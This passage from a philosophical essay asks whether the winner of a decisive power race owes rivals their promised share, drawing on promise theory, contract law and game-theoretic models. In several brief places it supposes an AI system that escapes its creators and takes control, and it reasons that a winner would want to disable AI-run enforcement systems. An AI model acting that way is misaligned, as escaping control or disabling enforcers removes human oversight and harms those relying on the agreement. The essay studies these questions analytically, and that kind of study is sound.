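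Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, attacks an earlier step. Raz held that promises bind because it is desirable that people should be able to bind themselves. Murphy replies that a power doesn't exist just because it would be desirable. A dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the university's rules allow it, even if a faculty committee would be a better judge. Where no rules exist, Raz treats the desirability of the power as sufficient proof that it exists. Murphy calls this inference extraordinary and says that Raz never defends it. In his view, it treats morality as the work of an imaginary legislator who would have had good reason to enact the rule, although nobody did.

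A sceptical winner can agree that a power to bind winners by promise would have been good for everyone, itself included, and still deny that the power exists. It is easy to infer that the power exists in the case of the division, because all the parties would be better off if it did.

### The assurance that the winner gave

Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, explains promissory obligation without appealing to any special power. He contrasts accounts based on the rules of a practice with accounts, like his own, on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. His account rests on what he calls Principle F. Suppose that A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be sure of it. A means to give B this assurance and has good reason to think he has succeeded, and both of them know all this. Then A must do it unless B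 agrees otherwise or A has some special justification. Scanlon defends the principle by arguing that people's reasons to want protection from this sort of deception outweigh others' reasons to deceive them.

Scanlon meant the principle to hold between strangers who share no customs. In his example, two hunters stand on opposite banks of a river, and each one's weapon has landed on the other's side. One leads the other to believe that he will throw hers back if she throws his. She does, and he walks off without returning hers. He has nothing to fear from her and will probably never see her again, but he has plainly cheated her. If the losers held back from an early attack because they trusted the division, a winner that keeps everything treats them the same way.

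A winner still has this duty even if it warns the others in good time that it means to keep everything. The lecture notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (Pomona College, 2023) explain that Scanlon's other principles about expectations let a person warn someone that she has misunderstood his intentions, whereas Principle F requires him to do what she expects.

The conditions in Principle F concern what the parties knew and intended when they signed, so the losers' later weakness does not cancel the duty. Later despair should not cancel it either, because people who give up hope of getting their share have not agreed to go without it. The duty is harder to explain if they never expected to get their share. Scanlon discusses a "Profligate Pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend does not believe the latest one. An account that bases promissory obligation on expectation has to deny that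 the pal is obligated or find another source for the obligation.

This case would be common among calculating rivals. Rivals who compare 4 with 3.70 will need more than a signature to feel assured. If the losers thought the winner was unlikely to keep the agreement, its promise gave them little assurance, so under Principle F it owes them little. The duty would then be weakest for the party with the worst record of keeping promises, which is hard to believe.

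It is also unclear why the losers should feel assured in the first place. People usually trust a promise because they think it obliges the promisor, but on the expectation account it obliges him only once they trust him. Kolodny and Wallace (2003) raised this circularity, which resembles Hodgson's, as an objection to Scanlon. They proposed that a shared custom of promising supplies the initial trust, and that betraying that trust then wrongs the person who had it. Great powers do have a custom of making treaties, but it gives them little reason to trust a party that can break its promises without consequence.

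Judith Jarvis Thomson's account is more demanding. She treats a promise as an invitation to rely on it, and on this kind of view a breach wrongs only a recipient who suffers some loss. A side that slowed its research because of the division may have lost a great deal by relying on it, but a side that would have been beaten anyway lost very little. Without the agreement, it would have had a gamble as good, on the logarithmic scale, as a certain 100 units. If the winner owed only compensation for the loss from relying on the promise, it might offer about 100 of the 10,000 units instead of the 5,000 it promised.

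Expectation accounts are weakest when the losers are extinct, because nobody remains for the winner to disappoint. Seana Shiffrin thinks that disappointed expectations cannot be the whole source of the duty to keep a promise. In her view, people need the power to make binding promises to have special relationships in a morally good way, under conditions of equal respect. She mainly has friends and intimates in mind, but her account might also apply to a winner and its rivals. Keeping a promise is one of the few ways a much stronger party can treat a weaker one as an equal, though the winner may not want to do so.

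### A useful practice

David Hume thought that promises make no sense apart from human conventions, and that the duty to keep them develops in two stages. First, people discover that they all gain from being able to rely on one another, so each keeps his word because he expects others to keep theirs and knows that nobody will trust him again if he fails. Then, with help from education and politicians, people come to feel moral approval for keeping promises and to despise those who break them.

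A winner that no longer needs its rivals' trust has lost its self-interested motive for keeping the promise. The moral feeling can outlast that motive, and people brought up to despise cheats will probably go on despising them after a victory. Their feeling does not depend on whether the losers still hope to receive their share, because the rules of promising require the promise to be kept either way. John Rawls based the practice account on fairness instead, arguing that those who choose to benefit from a just practice must also do their part in it.

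Practice accounts have trouble explaining to whom the winner owes the shares. The common-sense answer is the losers. Murphy, who defends Hume, concedes that a conventionalist has to deny this, since the duty comes from the practice's value to society. If the losers hold the claim, only they can waive it, but if society holds it and the winner's own members are now the only part of society with any say, they could excuse themselves. Hobbes similarly argued that someone who has bound himself only to himself is not really bound, because whoever can bind can release.

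Hume drew a harsher conclusion about unequal power in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but would not owe them justice, because justice would serve no purpose between such unequal parties. Hume counted keeping promises as part of justice. Losers who can never recover are in much the same position as these creatures, except that they were the winner's equals when they signed.

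If the losers have died out, whether the promise still binds the winner depends on what the custom of promising requires. Liberman cites Páll Árdal's point that a custom of keeping deathbed promises makes people's last moments happier. Parties that fear extinction would gain the same comfort from a custom of keeping agreed divisions even after the other parties have died out. But they would gain it before the outcome, and a winner with no surviving rivals has nobody left to reassure.

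### Learning that one has won

Whatever the source of the duty, a promisor can sometimes plead that circumstances have changed. A winner might say that it did not know it would win when it signed. No court could try the winner, but courts have long experience with such pleas, and their rules distinguish the cases more finely than most philosophers do.

In *Wood v. Boynton* (1885), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sale of an uncut diamond that neither side had recognised. Wood had been told the stone was probably a topaz. She refused a jeweller's offer of a dollar for it in the autumn of 1883, but accepted in December because she needed money. When the stone turned out to be a diamond worth about $700, she offered him $1.10, the price with interest, and sued when he would not give it back. The judges reasoned that nobody had cheated her and that either side could have found out what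 the stone was. They added that the jeweller would have been in the same position if he had paid $500 for a supposed diamond that turned out to be a topaz.

The case differs from the division in that Wood had already handed over the stone, whereas the winner still holds everything. The judges also left open whether Wood might have done better in a court of equity, which can set aside bargains on wider grounds. But the rule about ignorance is more general. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, someone who signs a contract knowing that he lacks exact knowledge of a material fact cannot escape it just because the fact turns out differently from what he had hoped.

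Under section 154 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the agreement gives it that risk, if it knew that its knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient, or if a court finds it reasonable to place the risk there. The division expressly requires whoever wins to hand over the agreed share, and the parties signed because they knew that they could not tell who would win. The winner therefore bears the risk on both of the first two grounds.

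Courts do relieve parties who share a false belief about what they are dealing with. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), Michigan's highest court let a seller refuse to deliver a cow that both sides had believed barren and that turned out to be pregnant. They thought they knew what the cow was, whereas Wood and the jeweller knew they were unsure what the stone was. A winner could make a similar plea if the contest was already over when it signed, perhaps because its engineers had made the decisive breakthrough a week earlier and had not yet reported it. Both sides would then have insured against a risk that no longer existed.

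Under section 157 of the Restatement, a party that carelessly failed to learn the facts can still obtain relief for mistake, provided that it acted in good faith and met reasonable standards of fair dealing. This might help a party that put its chances of winning at 50% when they were really 97%, but only if it had not knowingly relied on a rough guess. Winning a contest that was open at the time of signing does not show that the party was mistaken when it signed.

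International law deals with changed circumstances through the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"). The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Victory does not meet the first condition, because the whole agreement was about what to do when somebody won. An unforeseen discovery might qualify, such as finding new uses for the 10,000 units after the victory. Either side could then ask for new terms, but the winner could not use the discovery as a reason to give nothing.

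Efficient breach sounds closest to the winner's reasoning. Some economists of law argue that a party should break a contract when it gains more than the other side loses, provided it pays enough compensation to leave the other side as well off as performance would have. The winner gains little from this, because it must compensate the loser with 5,000 units or something the loser values just as much. It can come out ahead only if it has something that matters more to the loser than to itself, such as control of particular places, and then the loser would probably agree to a swap.

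### Threats and false promises

The winner has a better argument against being bound if the losers obtained its promise improperly. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Owens (2007) distinguishes two explanations of why duress and deception make promises invalid. On the fault account, they do so when the recipient was wrong to obtain the promise that way. On the injury account, they do so when obtaining it that way wrongs the promisor. Suppose one side gets its rival to sign by threatening to attack a small third country whose people the rival cares about. The threat is wrong, so the promise is invalid on the fault account. On the injury account, it is invalid only if the threat also wrongs the rival.

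Each side signs for fear that the other will win and take everything. If this fear were enough to void a promise, it would void the losers' promises too, and no division between rivals would bind anyone. Hobbes went further and held that where there is no state, a promise made out of fear is binding, even a promise of ransom to an enemy. But the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that one state obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force.

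A weak state might offer a neighbour half of the future because the neighbour has massed troops on its border, and then win against the odds. *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai 2019) describes the dominant view that a coerced promise gives the coercer no right to performance and the victim no new reason to perform. Shiffrin agrees that the coercer gains no right, but argues that the promise can still change the victim's moral position if the victim initiated it rather than accepting terms the coercer dictated. On her view, the victorious state would owe its neighbour nothing, but it might have some reason to honour an offer it had made itself.

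A false promise by the losers gives the winner a stronger excuse than Machiavelli's remark that men are bad. If the winner discovers plans from before the signing that show the losers intended to renege, then they obtained its promise by deception. That wronged the winner, so its promise fails on either account. The evidence has to show what these particular losers intended when they signed. Losers who signed in good faith deceived nobody, even if they would later have given in to the temptation to renege, as the winner is now considering doing.

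### When the losers would use their share for evil

The promise is hardest to keep when the winner believes that the losers will do something terrible with their share. For example, animal welfarists might win and find that the deal requires them to leave vast wild habitats, with all the suffering in them, to the deep ecologists. It would be worse if the losers meant to create conscious beings in order to torment them.

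Grotius, a seventeenth-century jurist quoted by Owens, held that no promise can oblige us to do what is unlawful in itself, because a promise gets its force from the promisor's own power and nobody has the power to do such things. A winner could argue that it never had the right to give anybody the means of torment. In a similar case in Plato's *Republic*, a man has borrowed weapons from a friend who has since gone mad, and everyone agrees that the borrower should not return them. But the friend has changed since he lent the weapons, whereas the losers still want what they wanted when the winner made its deal with them.

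*Promising to Do Wrong*, an article in an undergraduate journal, distinguishes promises to do something wicked, such as stealing or killing, from promises to do something acceptable but worse than an alternative, such as giving funds to a classics department. The winner may confuse the two. A totalizing view assigns a worth to every use of every resource, so it will count almost everything the losers do with their share as worse than an alternative. If that were enough to release the winner, the division would never have bound anybody, because all the parties knew that the others would spend resources in ways they thought inferior. To be released, the winner has to show that the losers' plans are wicked, by a standard it would have accepted from them if they had won.

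Owens doubts that anyone has drawn this line successfully. Emptying a bank vault is not wrong in itself, since security firms do it every day. Thomson proposed that a wicked promise does not bind because the recipient is at fault for accepting it, knowing that keeping it will probably wrong somebody. Owens replies that the promisor is usually the one who must work out how to keep a promise. He is inclined to think that even wicked promises can bind. A getaway driver who is about to lose his nerve would be relieved if the gang released him before the raid, and Owens thinks this relief is hard to explain unless the promise had bound him. The driver should still stay at home, because other considerations can justify breaking an obligation.

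Breaking a promise wrongs the person it was made to, even when the breach is justified. Owens imagines someone who promises a limited supply of a life-saving drug to one group, then learns that another group could save more lives with it. He may be right to give it to the second group, but he has wronged the first and ought to ask their forgiveness, which he would not need to do if he had never promised. On this view, a winner that cannot in conscience fund torment still owes the losers something. It could hand over their share on condition that they not use it for torment, or spend it on whichever of their aims it can tolerate.

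If the winning system just adds the 5,000 units to its own, nobody, perhaps including the system itself, can tell whether it acted from conscience or self-interest. It could remove the doubt by leaving the units unused or by using them for something both sides value.

The winner has a stronger argument when it appeals to the victims. The beings whom the losers would torment did not sign the deal, and two parties cannot waive the rights of a third. This seems enough to release the winner from that part of the deal when the victims would clearly have a complaint. The argument is less convincing for the deep ecologists, because the parties already disagreed when they signed about whether wild animals have a claim against people who leave them alone. Welfarists who thought it intolerable to leave the animals alone could have insisted on a clause about it while they still had something to bargain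 with.

### Who made the promise

A value system such as utilitarianism cannot make or accept a promise, and Stephen Darwall regards acceptance as a condition of there being one. But the parties to a division are the holders of the value systems, who can do both. Raz allowed that institutions, like people, have normative powers, although he thought the value of institutions' powers needs a somewhat different explanation. States make treaties that bind later governments whose members signed nothing. So if the winner is a state that signed the agreement, the state itself owes the shares.

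A loose movement is harder to bind, because nobody has authority to sign for it. If a dozen utilitarians sign the division and a thirteenth, who had no part in it, later gains control of everything, she has made no promise, though she may owe the losers something out of fairness if the division helped her win.

Suppose instead that a signatory state builds an AI system that ends up in control. The system promised nothing, but it received its power from a signatory, so it may inherit the promise as an heir inherits an estate's debts. This comparison is convincing as long as the system acts on the state's behalf. But if the system has escaped and pursues its own aims, the state has lost along with the other signatories.

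The same uncertainty applies to the losers. Suppose the last deep ecologists abandon their view after losing, perhaps because the winner persuaded them. If the winner made its promise to these people, they can still claim their share and spend it on something else, or release the winner from the promise. If it promised instead to use resources for the cause, it is doubtful whether people who no longer believe in the cause can release the winner.

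### A winner to whom promises mean nothing

A winner might accept everything about how the promise was made and still find nothing in its values that makes promises matter. Hume observed that parents are naturally inclined to look after their children, but that people have no inclination to keep promises apart from their sense of duty and, he would add, their self-interest. Once it has won, the winner no longer has an interest in the losers' trust, so if it also lacks a sense of duty, it has no motive on Hume's account to keep the promise.

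If promises bind people whatever they want, the losers still have a just complaint when the winner breaks the agreement. But a winner with no desire to keep the promise will hear that complaint much as Owen Wingrave, in Bernard Williams's example, hears his family's appeals to military tradition when he has no desire to join the army.

According to Owens, Shiffrin holds that someone who promises a wicked act misrepresents himself, because he claims to take on an obligation that he cannot have. A party that believes no promise ever binds does much the same whenever it signs one. If its values condemn deceiving people, it should have told the others that it was only predicting what it would do, so that they knew how little to rely on its signature. By keeping quiet, it has already wronged them. Keeping the agreed division would not undo the deception, but it would at least ensure that they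 lost nothing by it.

Most people who might sign a division do believe, when they sign, that promises bind them. Some may stop believing it once they have won. The losers could then reasonably ask what argument changed the winners' minds, because the victory shows only which side was stronger or luckier, not whether promises bind.

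## Reputation, retaliation and what a winner can still lose

A winner that thinks no promise binds it may still want others to trust it. Brian Tomasik applied this kind of argument to value systems in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), including for readers who care nothing for their rivals' aims. He advised them to help other value systems when the help benefits the others a lot and requires little sacrifice, and to stop if the others don't cooperate.

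His example is a university fair where two clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, and each club thinks the other's editor is harmful. Members can help organise the fair, which brings recruits to both clubs, or improve their own booth. Each club counts its own recruits as 1 and the other club's as −0.5. If both clubs help with the fair, each scores 10, and if both work on their booths, each scores 7.5. If only one helps, it scores −2.5 and the other scores 20. Working on the booth is therefore better by 10 whatever the other club does. But if the fair happens every year, a club that leaves the work to its rival can expect the same treatment next time.

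Tomasik gives other reasons that also depend on how people react. People feel gratitude and indebtedness even when they have nothing more to gain. Outsiders hear how a group treats those who disagree with it. Each act of cooperation strengthens norms that help nations live in peace. He accepts that these reasons, which include most of his stronger ones, matter only if others can see what one does. He tells readers tempted to cheat in secret that one slip could ruin their reputation and that it is best to be someone who really wants to help.

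Surviving losers would notice that their shares had not arrived, so the winner could not hide its breach from them, but it may have nothing to fear from being found out. Tomasik says his advice applies more strongly the more powerful the other value system is, and the losers have no power left. He also meant it for favours that require little sacrifice. Giving up half of 10,000 units lowers the outcome's value from 4 to 3.70 on the logarithmic scale, which a winner might consider a small loss, but a winner with linear values would lose half of everything it could achieve.

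### When sharing pays for the party in power

Retaliation can hold an agreement together when the parties keep meeting and a breach gains less now than it loses in later cooperation. To find out how strong the threat must be, suppose that in the two-power example 10,000 units arrive every period instead of once, and the party in power decides who gets them. In each period, as before, everything is worth 4, half is worth 3.70 and nothing (strictly, 1 unit) is worth 0. After each period, power passes to the other party with chance *e*. Both parties discount each period to a fraction *d* of the one before. If a party in power ever takes everything, whoever is in power takes everything from then on.

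1. Under the division, each party gets 3.70 in every period. The discounted total is 3.70 × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = 3.70/(1 − *d*).
2. After a breach, let *P* be the expected total for the party in power and *O* the total for the party out of power. Then *P* = 4 + *d*[(1 − *e*)*P* + *eO*], and *O* = *d*[*eP* + (1 − *e*)*O*].
3. Adding the two equations gives *P* + *O* = 4/(1 − *d*), because one of the parties always has everything. Subtracting them gives *P* − *O* = 4/(1 − *d* + 2*de*).
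4. Half the sum of these two results is *P* = 2/(1 − *d*) + 2/(1 − *d* + 2*de*).
5. Sharing is at least as good as a breach when 3.70/(1 − *d*) ≥ *P*. This simplifies to 3.40*de* ≥ 0.30(1 − *d*), or *e* ≥ 0.089 × (1 − *d*)/*d* with unrounded logarithms.

The 0.30 is what the party in power gains now by taking everything. After a breach, each party eventually has everything half the time, so it averages 2 per period instead of 3.70. The 3.40 is twice that loss of 1.70. At *d* = 0.95, sharing is worthwhile if the chance of losing power is at least about 0.5% per period.

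| Chance per period that power changes hands | Total from sharing | Total from taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.1% | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| 0.5% | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| 1% | 74.0 | 69.0 |
| 10% | 74.0 | 48.3 |

If power never changes hands, taking everything is better however patient the party is, because a permanent ruler gains 0.30 in every period.

If a period is a year, a party with a 0.5% chance of losing power each year can expect to rule for about 200 years. Few governments have lasted that long, so a ruling party with these values would ordinarily have good reason to share. A more patient party should share even when the chance is lower. At *d* = 0.999, the threshold is about 1 in 11,000 each year.

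These results depend on diminishing value. On a linear scale where everything is worth 4, half is worth 2. If the parties take turns having everything, each averages 2 per period in the long run, which is no worse than sharing, and the party now in power gets more than that at the start. So no value of *e* gives it a reason to accept an even split.

The example also uses the harshest threat available, since a party out of power gets nothing. If this threat can't hold the deal together, a milder one won't. But the losers may not carry out the harshest threat. When they return to power, both sides would do better if they resumed sharing, and a ruler that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from breaking the deal.

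### Parties that take turns in power

In *A Theory of Political Compromise*, Dixit, Grossman and Gul studied a more general version of this situation. Two parties divide a fixed pie in each of an endless series of periods. The party in power has the final say, and the parties' strength rises and falls by chance. Any compromise must rest on tacit cooperation. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), reports that the ruling party's share depends both on its present strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last came to power.

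A party at the height of its power has the most to gain from a breach, so the others must offer it more to keep it in the agreement. In a related model in *Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011), part of this extra comes as a larger share in later periods, which would explain why a party can keep some of its gains after it has weakened. If the parties to a division let the winner revise its share this way whenever its position improved, the winner would end up with everything, because the losers would have no threat left.

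Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that, in their model, the more likely the ruling party is to stay in power, the fewer fully efficient divisions can last. In such a division, what each person gets stays the same from period to period, so its value doesn't depend on who rules. But a party that expects to stay in power gains more from a breach, because it expects to keep enjoying the proceeds, and a final victory is the extreme case. This result challenges the common belief that stable power leads to better policy. Many economists inferred that belief from Mancur Olson's contrast between a roving bandit, who plunders and moves on, and a long-lived dictator, who has reason to care about his subjects' future output.

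Rulers in this model also have reason to share because the other groups do part of the work. If a ruler breaks the agreement, these groups stop producing, since the ruler would take whatever they made. The ruler makes one large gain and then has to live on its own labour. Even a winner that could never fall from power would face this loss if it needed the losers' skills or effort, but not if its machines could do all the work.

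Acemoglu and colleagues compared a ruling party that has a 60% chance of staying in power each period with one that has a 90% chance. Before the parties know who will rule first, both prefer the 60% chance. Once they know, they may no longer agree, so the economists do not expect societies to move towards institutions under which power changes hands more often. A winner would be even less inclined to give its rivals a chance to regain power.

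Formal protection for the weaker party can also backfire. According to *The dynamics of political compromise*, constitutional supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain the use of power, can reduce compromise. A likely reason is that a protected party has less to fear from losing office. In the two-power example, if a rule guaranteed 10 of the 10,000 units to whichever party was out of power, the minimum chance of losing power that makes sharing worthwhile would rise from about 0.5% to about 0.7% per period.

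In both models, the chance of losing power doesn't depend on what the winner does. A real winner could use the losers' share to make sure they never regained power. If a breach reduced *e* to zero, the winner would do better by breaching than by sharing, however likely a change of power had been before.

### Who is left to impress

Once the losers can't retaliate, the winner has a reputational reason to keep the division only if a breach would lead somebody else to act in a way that hurts it. On the logarithmic scale, keeping the division is worth 3.70. If reneging brings a chance *r* of losing everything for good, it is worth 4 × (1 − *r*), which is less than 3.70 when *r* is above about 7.5%. With linear values, *r* has to be above 50% for keeping the division to be better. Dangers that the winner would face either way do not count toward *r*.

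The observers who matter most are probably inside the winning side. Many of a victorious state's generals, regions and parties, or a victorious coalition's allies, depend on promises from the same leaders. If they see those leaders cheat a partner that has lost its power, they can expect the same treatment when they lose theirs, and some may act while they still can. Hobbes's second reply to the Fool, that nobody can do without allies, still applies to these leaders.

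But members of the winning side also gain from the breach. Leaders with an extra 5,000 units can pay well for loyalty, and they can say that enemies never deserved the treatment that friends get. The risk of a revolt could well exceed 7.5% just after the victory, when it is still unclear who commands what. Leaders could deal with that by paying the losers at first and stopping once their own position felt secure. For a single ruler with obedient machines, or an AI system with no factions, the risk may be close to zero.

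Countries that had no part in the deal can condemn the winner but can't stop it. Tomasik quotes a passage about the many reluctant states that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s and 1990s, when joining had become what a good international citizen did. Those states lived among others whose disapproval could harm them. A winner benefits from bystanders' goodwill only if the bystanders can offer something the winner can't take or make for itself.

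The winner might later face new rivals among its own distant settlements. According to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever receives them first could in principle hold them indefinitely. That would stop old enemies from reconquering what the winner had taken, but it might also stop the winner from controlling settlements that had developed interests of their own. The winner would then have to bargain with them, and its record of keeping promises would matter again. However, the settlers would be descended from the winning side and might not care how it had treated its defeated rivals.

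The winner might also meet a civilization from elsewhere that prefers to deal with parties that keep their word. For the breach to ruin the winner, such a civilization would have to exist within reach, find out what had happened, care about it, and be strong enough to act. If each of these conditions had a 50% chance of holding given the ones before it, the combined chance would be about 6%, below the 7.5% threshold. The real chance may be much lower, since the winner would control most of the evidence. The meeting might also be millions of years away, so a winner that discounts the future even slightly would give it almost no weight.

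A breach would also harm the winner's reputation only if these observers learned something from it. They would learn nothing if they already assumed that anyone able to take everything would do so. They would learn much more from seeing the winner keep the agreement, because an unscrupulous winner would break it. In that case, the winner's main reputational reason to keep the agreement is that doing so might earn rewards, which a winner seldom needs.

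### How final a victory can be

A winner may be wrong to think that it has won for good. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that even an immortal power would keep the same values. He notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less forever and still change their values greatly, and that software doesn't die but often changes and decays. Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he counts this idea among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

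These doubts help the losers only if power might return to them, or to people who would reward the winner for treating the losers well. Most of Hanson's examples are organisations that survive while their values change. If the winner's successors wanted something new, they would have no particular reason to punish it for cheating the losers or reward it for giving them their share.

Suppose the winner thinks there is a chance *s* that power will keep changing hands between it and its old rivals, and a chance 1 − *s* that its victory is final. If it is very patient and reneges, it can expect about 2 per period in the first case and 4 in the second, for an average of 4 − 2*s*. This is less than 3.70 when *s* is above about 15%. The threshold is twice the 7.5% found earlier because a party that loses power in this way can expect to hold it again half the time. The figure of 1 in 11,000 per year,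 by contrast, applies to a winner that is certain the risk will never go away.

Someone who took Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts seriously might put *s* above 15% just after the victory. But the winner can reduce *s* by keeping the losers' share, whereas handing it over gives them the means to return. Handing it over is safe insurance only if the losers would share in turn once they were strong again. If they could then win for good, they would be as tempted to keep everything as the winner is now.

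### Keeping a penalty in place

Parties that foresee this problem might try to make sure that reneging always carries a penalty. Moorhouse discusses several ways to do this and admits that all of them have weaknesses.

The two powers could grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win and each can punish small breaches by the other. For this to work, each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about future cooperation. American and Soviet arms treaties such as SALT and START similarly relied on satellites and inspections to let each side observe the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Moorhouse mainly worries that one side might secretly build up the technology it needed to break away. The missile treaty also suggests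 that such limits last only while both sides need them, since the United States withdrew in 2002, as the terms allowed, about a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Another option is to renegotiate in stages. The first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to bargain again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. But whichever side is stronger at the renegotiation will demand better terms. Both sides can foresee this, so they may race for a stronger bargaining position, and the first agreement might break down.

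Each side could also hand over decisions to AI systems that would punish a breach even when it was too late for punishment to do any good. Moorhouse compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterstrike even if the country's leaders were dead, except that AI systems could answer a small breach with a small penalty. A party could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the deal. To deter a winner from breaking an even split, the system would have to destroy at least half of what the winner would otherwise hold. Such a penalty works on winners with either linear or logarithmic values, whereas the loss of future sharing does not work on both.

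The system doesn't have to be certain to work to deter a winner. If it would destroy everything, a 7.5% chance that it works is enough to deter a winner with logarithmic values, though a linear winner has to think the chance is at least 50%. Deterrence therefore depends on what the winner believes about its own system, and the winner's engineers may know of a flaw. Moorhouse worries that the other side can't easily check what the system would do.

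The powers could jointly build an enforcer, such as a military force controlled by AI systems and strong enough to stop either of them from defecting. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing for either side to capture. Moorhouse thinks this might be less of a problem with AI controllers, because the parties could design them together and in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. The powers could also merge some functions, as European states did with trade policy and currency, until each depended heavily on the other. Moorhouse concedes that monitoring and enforcement would be largely untested if the parties signed early, and that leaders might find the most promising AI devices too strange to trust.

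If one of these arrangements works imperfectly, the stronger party has a prudential reason to hand over the agreed share, since it may lose more from the penalty than it would gain by keeping everything. But this reason comes only from the penalty, which would give it just as much reason to obey terms its rival had extorted, or to give a share to someone it had promised nothing. The stronger party would also have a motive to disable the system, and if it succeeded, it would have no more reason to hand over the share than if nobody had built one. Before the outcome is known, every party should therefore want a system that nobody can disable, including itself.

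## Being the kind of party that keeps its word

A winner has every motive to disable outside penalties and enforcers, but its own character may be harder to disable. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver around stops, and the man offers a large reward for a lift home, which he can't pay until they arrive. He is purely self-interested and unable to lie convincingly. He knows he would not pay, because paying would bring him nothing once he was home. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

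*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a stranded man who will soon die of thirst. A driver who has spent his life learning to read honesty in people's faces could take him to town, where the man would pay him $1,000 from a cash machine. A man who always pays his debts gets to town and is $1,000 poorer, but a man who decides afresh at each moment what would be best for him never gets there, because the driver can see that he wouldn't pay.

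A winner deciding whether to hand over the losers' shares is like the man at the cash machine, because it has already received what it wanted from the agreement. If the man has a reason to pay a driver who can do nothing more for him, the winner may have a similar reason to share.

### How often others must see through a reneger

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier used cases like this to argue that even self-interested people have reason to be moral. He compared a straightforward maximizer, who always does what best serves her aims at the time, with a constrained maximizer. The constrained maximizer has the same sort of aims, but she keeps agreements that benefit both sides, even when breaking one would serve her better, as long as she expects the other side to keep them too. As MacIntosh summarizes the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, being a constrained maximizer brings the highest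 utility a person can in practice get from dealing with others, so it is rational to become one, and then rational to behave as one.

A person would do even better by seeming to be a constrained maximizer and cheating. Gauthier's answer was that people are "translucent", meaning that others judge their intentions imperfectly but better than by guessing. He worked out how good this judgement has to be. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the people one meets are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, he fools her with probability *q*. Gauthier illustrated the condition with a case in which the outcomes are evenly spaced. Cheating successfully is better than cooperating, cooperating is better than having no deal, and having no deal is better than falling for a cheat, each by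 the same amount. Constrained maximizers then do better if

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

The two-power division has the same four outcomes, but with very different spacing. Before anyone knows who will win, they are worth:

- 3.85 to a reneger whose rival trusts it and keeps its word, since it gets 4 if it wins and 3.70 if it loses
- 3.70 to a party that keeps its word and has a rival that does too
- 2 to a party with no deal
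- 1.85 to a party that keeps its word and trusts a reneger, since it gets 3.70 if it wins and 0 if it loses

With these figures, Gauthier's general condition becomes *p*/*q* > 1 + 0.089/*r*.

| Share of parties that keep their word | Minimum *p*/*q*, evenly spaced case | Minimum *p*/*q*, two-power division |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 2 | 1.09 |
| Half | 3 | 1.18 |
| One in ten | 11 | 1.89 |

Successful reneging adds only 0.15 to a deal that is already worth 1.70 more than the gamble, so even a slight ability to tell honest parties from renegers can make honesty the better choice.

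In the simplest case, the rival is certain to keep its word and never mistakes an honest party for a reneger. If it detects a reneger with probability *d* and refuses to sign, planning to renege is worth 3.85 − 1.85*d*. This is less than the 3.70 that being honest is worth when *d* is above about 8%. Real rivals also mistake some honest parties for renegers. If they turned away honest parties a fifth of the time, being honest would be worth only about 3.36, and they would have to detect more than about 27% of renegers for honesty to be the better plan.

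The less a deal gains the parties, the more often rivals must see through renegers for honesty to be the better choice. In Tomasik's race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, a compromise is worth 60 to each side and total victory is worth 100. A reneger whose rival trusts it can expect 80, so honesty is better only if rivals see through more than two-thirds of renegers. Two parties with linear values who want the same resources gain nothing from an even split, so neither benefits from being trustworthy.

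Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The 8% figure applies to such a case because it assumes the rival is honest. Two calculating parties would each have to decide whether to become honest while the other was making the same decision. If either expected the other to become a reneger, it would gain nothing by becoming honest.

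The rival may also be judging the wrong people. Unlike the stranded man, who makes the promise and later reaches the cash machine himself, a state that signs a division may have different leaders when it wins. Even an excellent judge of the negotiators could therefore be wrong about the people who will control the resources. Experiments are needed to find out how well anyone judges such things.

### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

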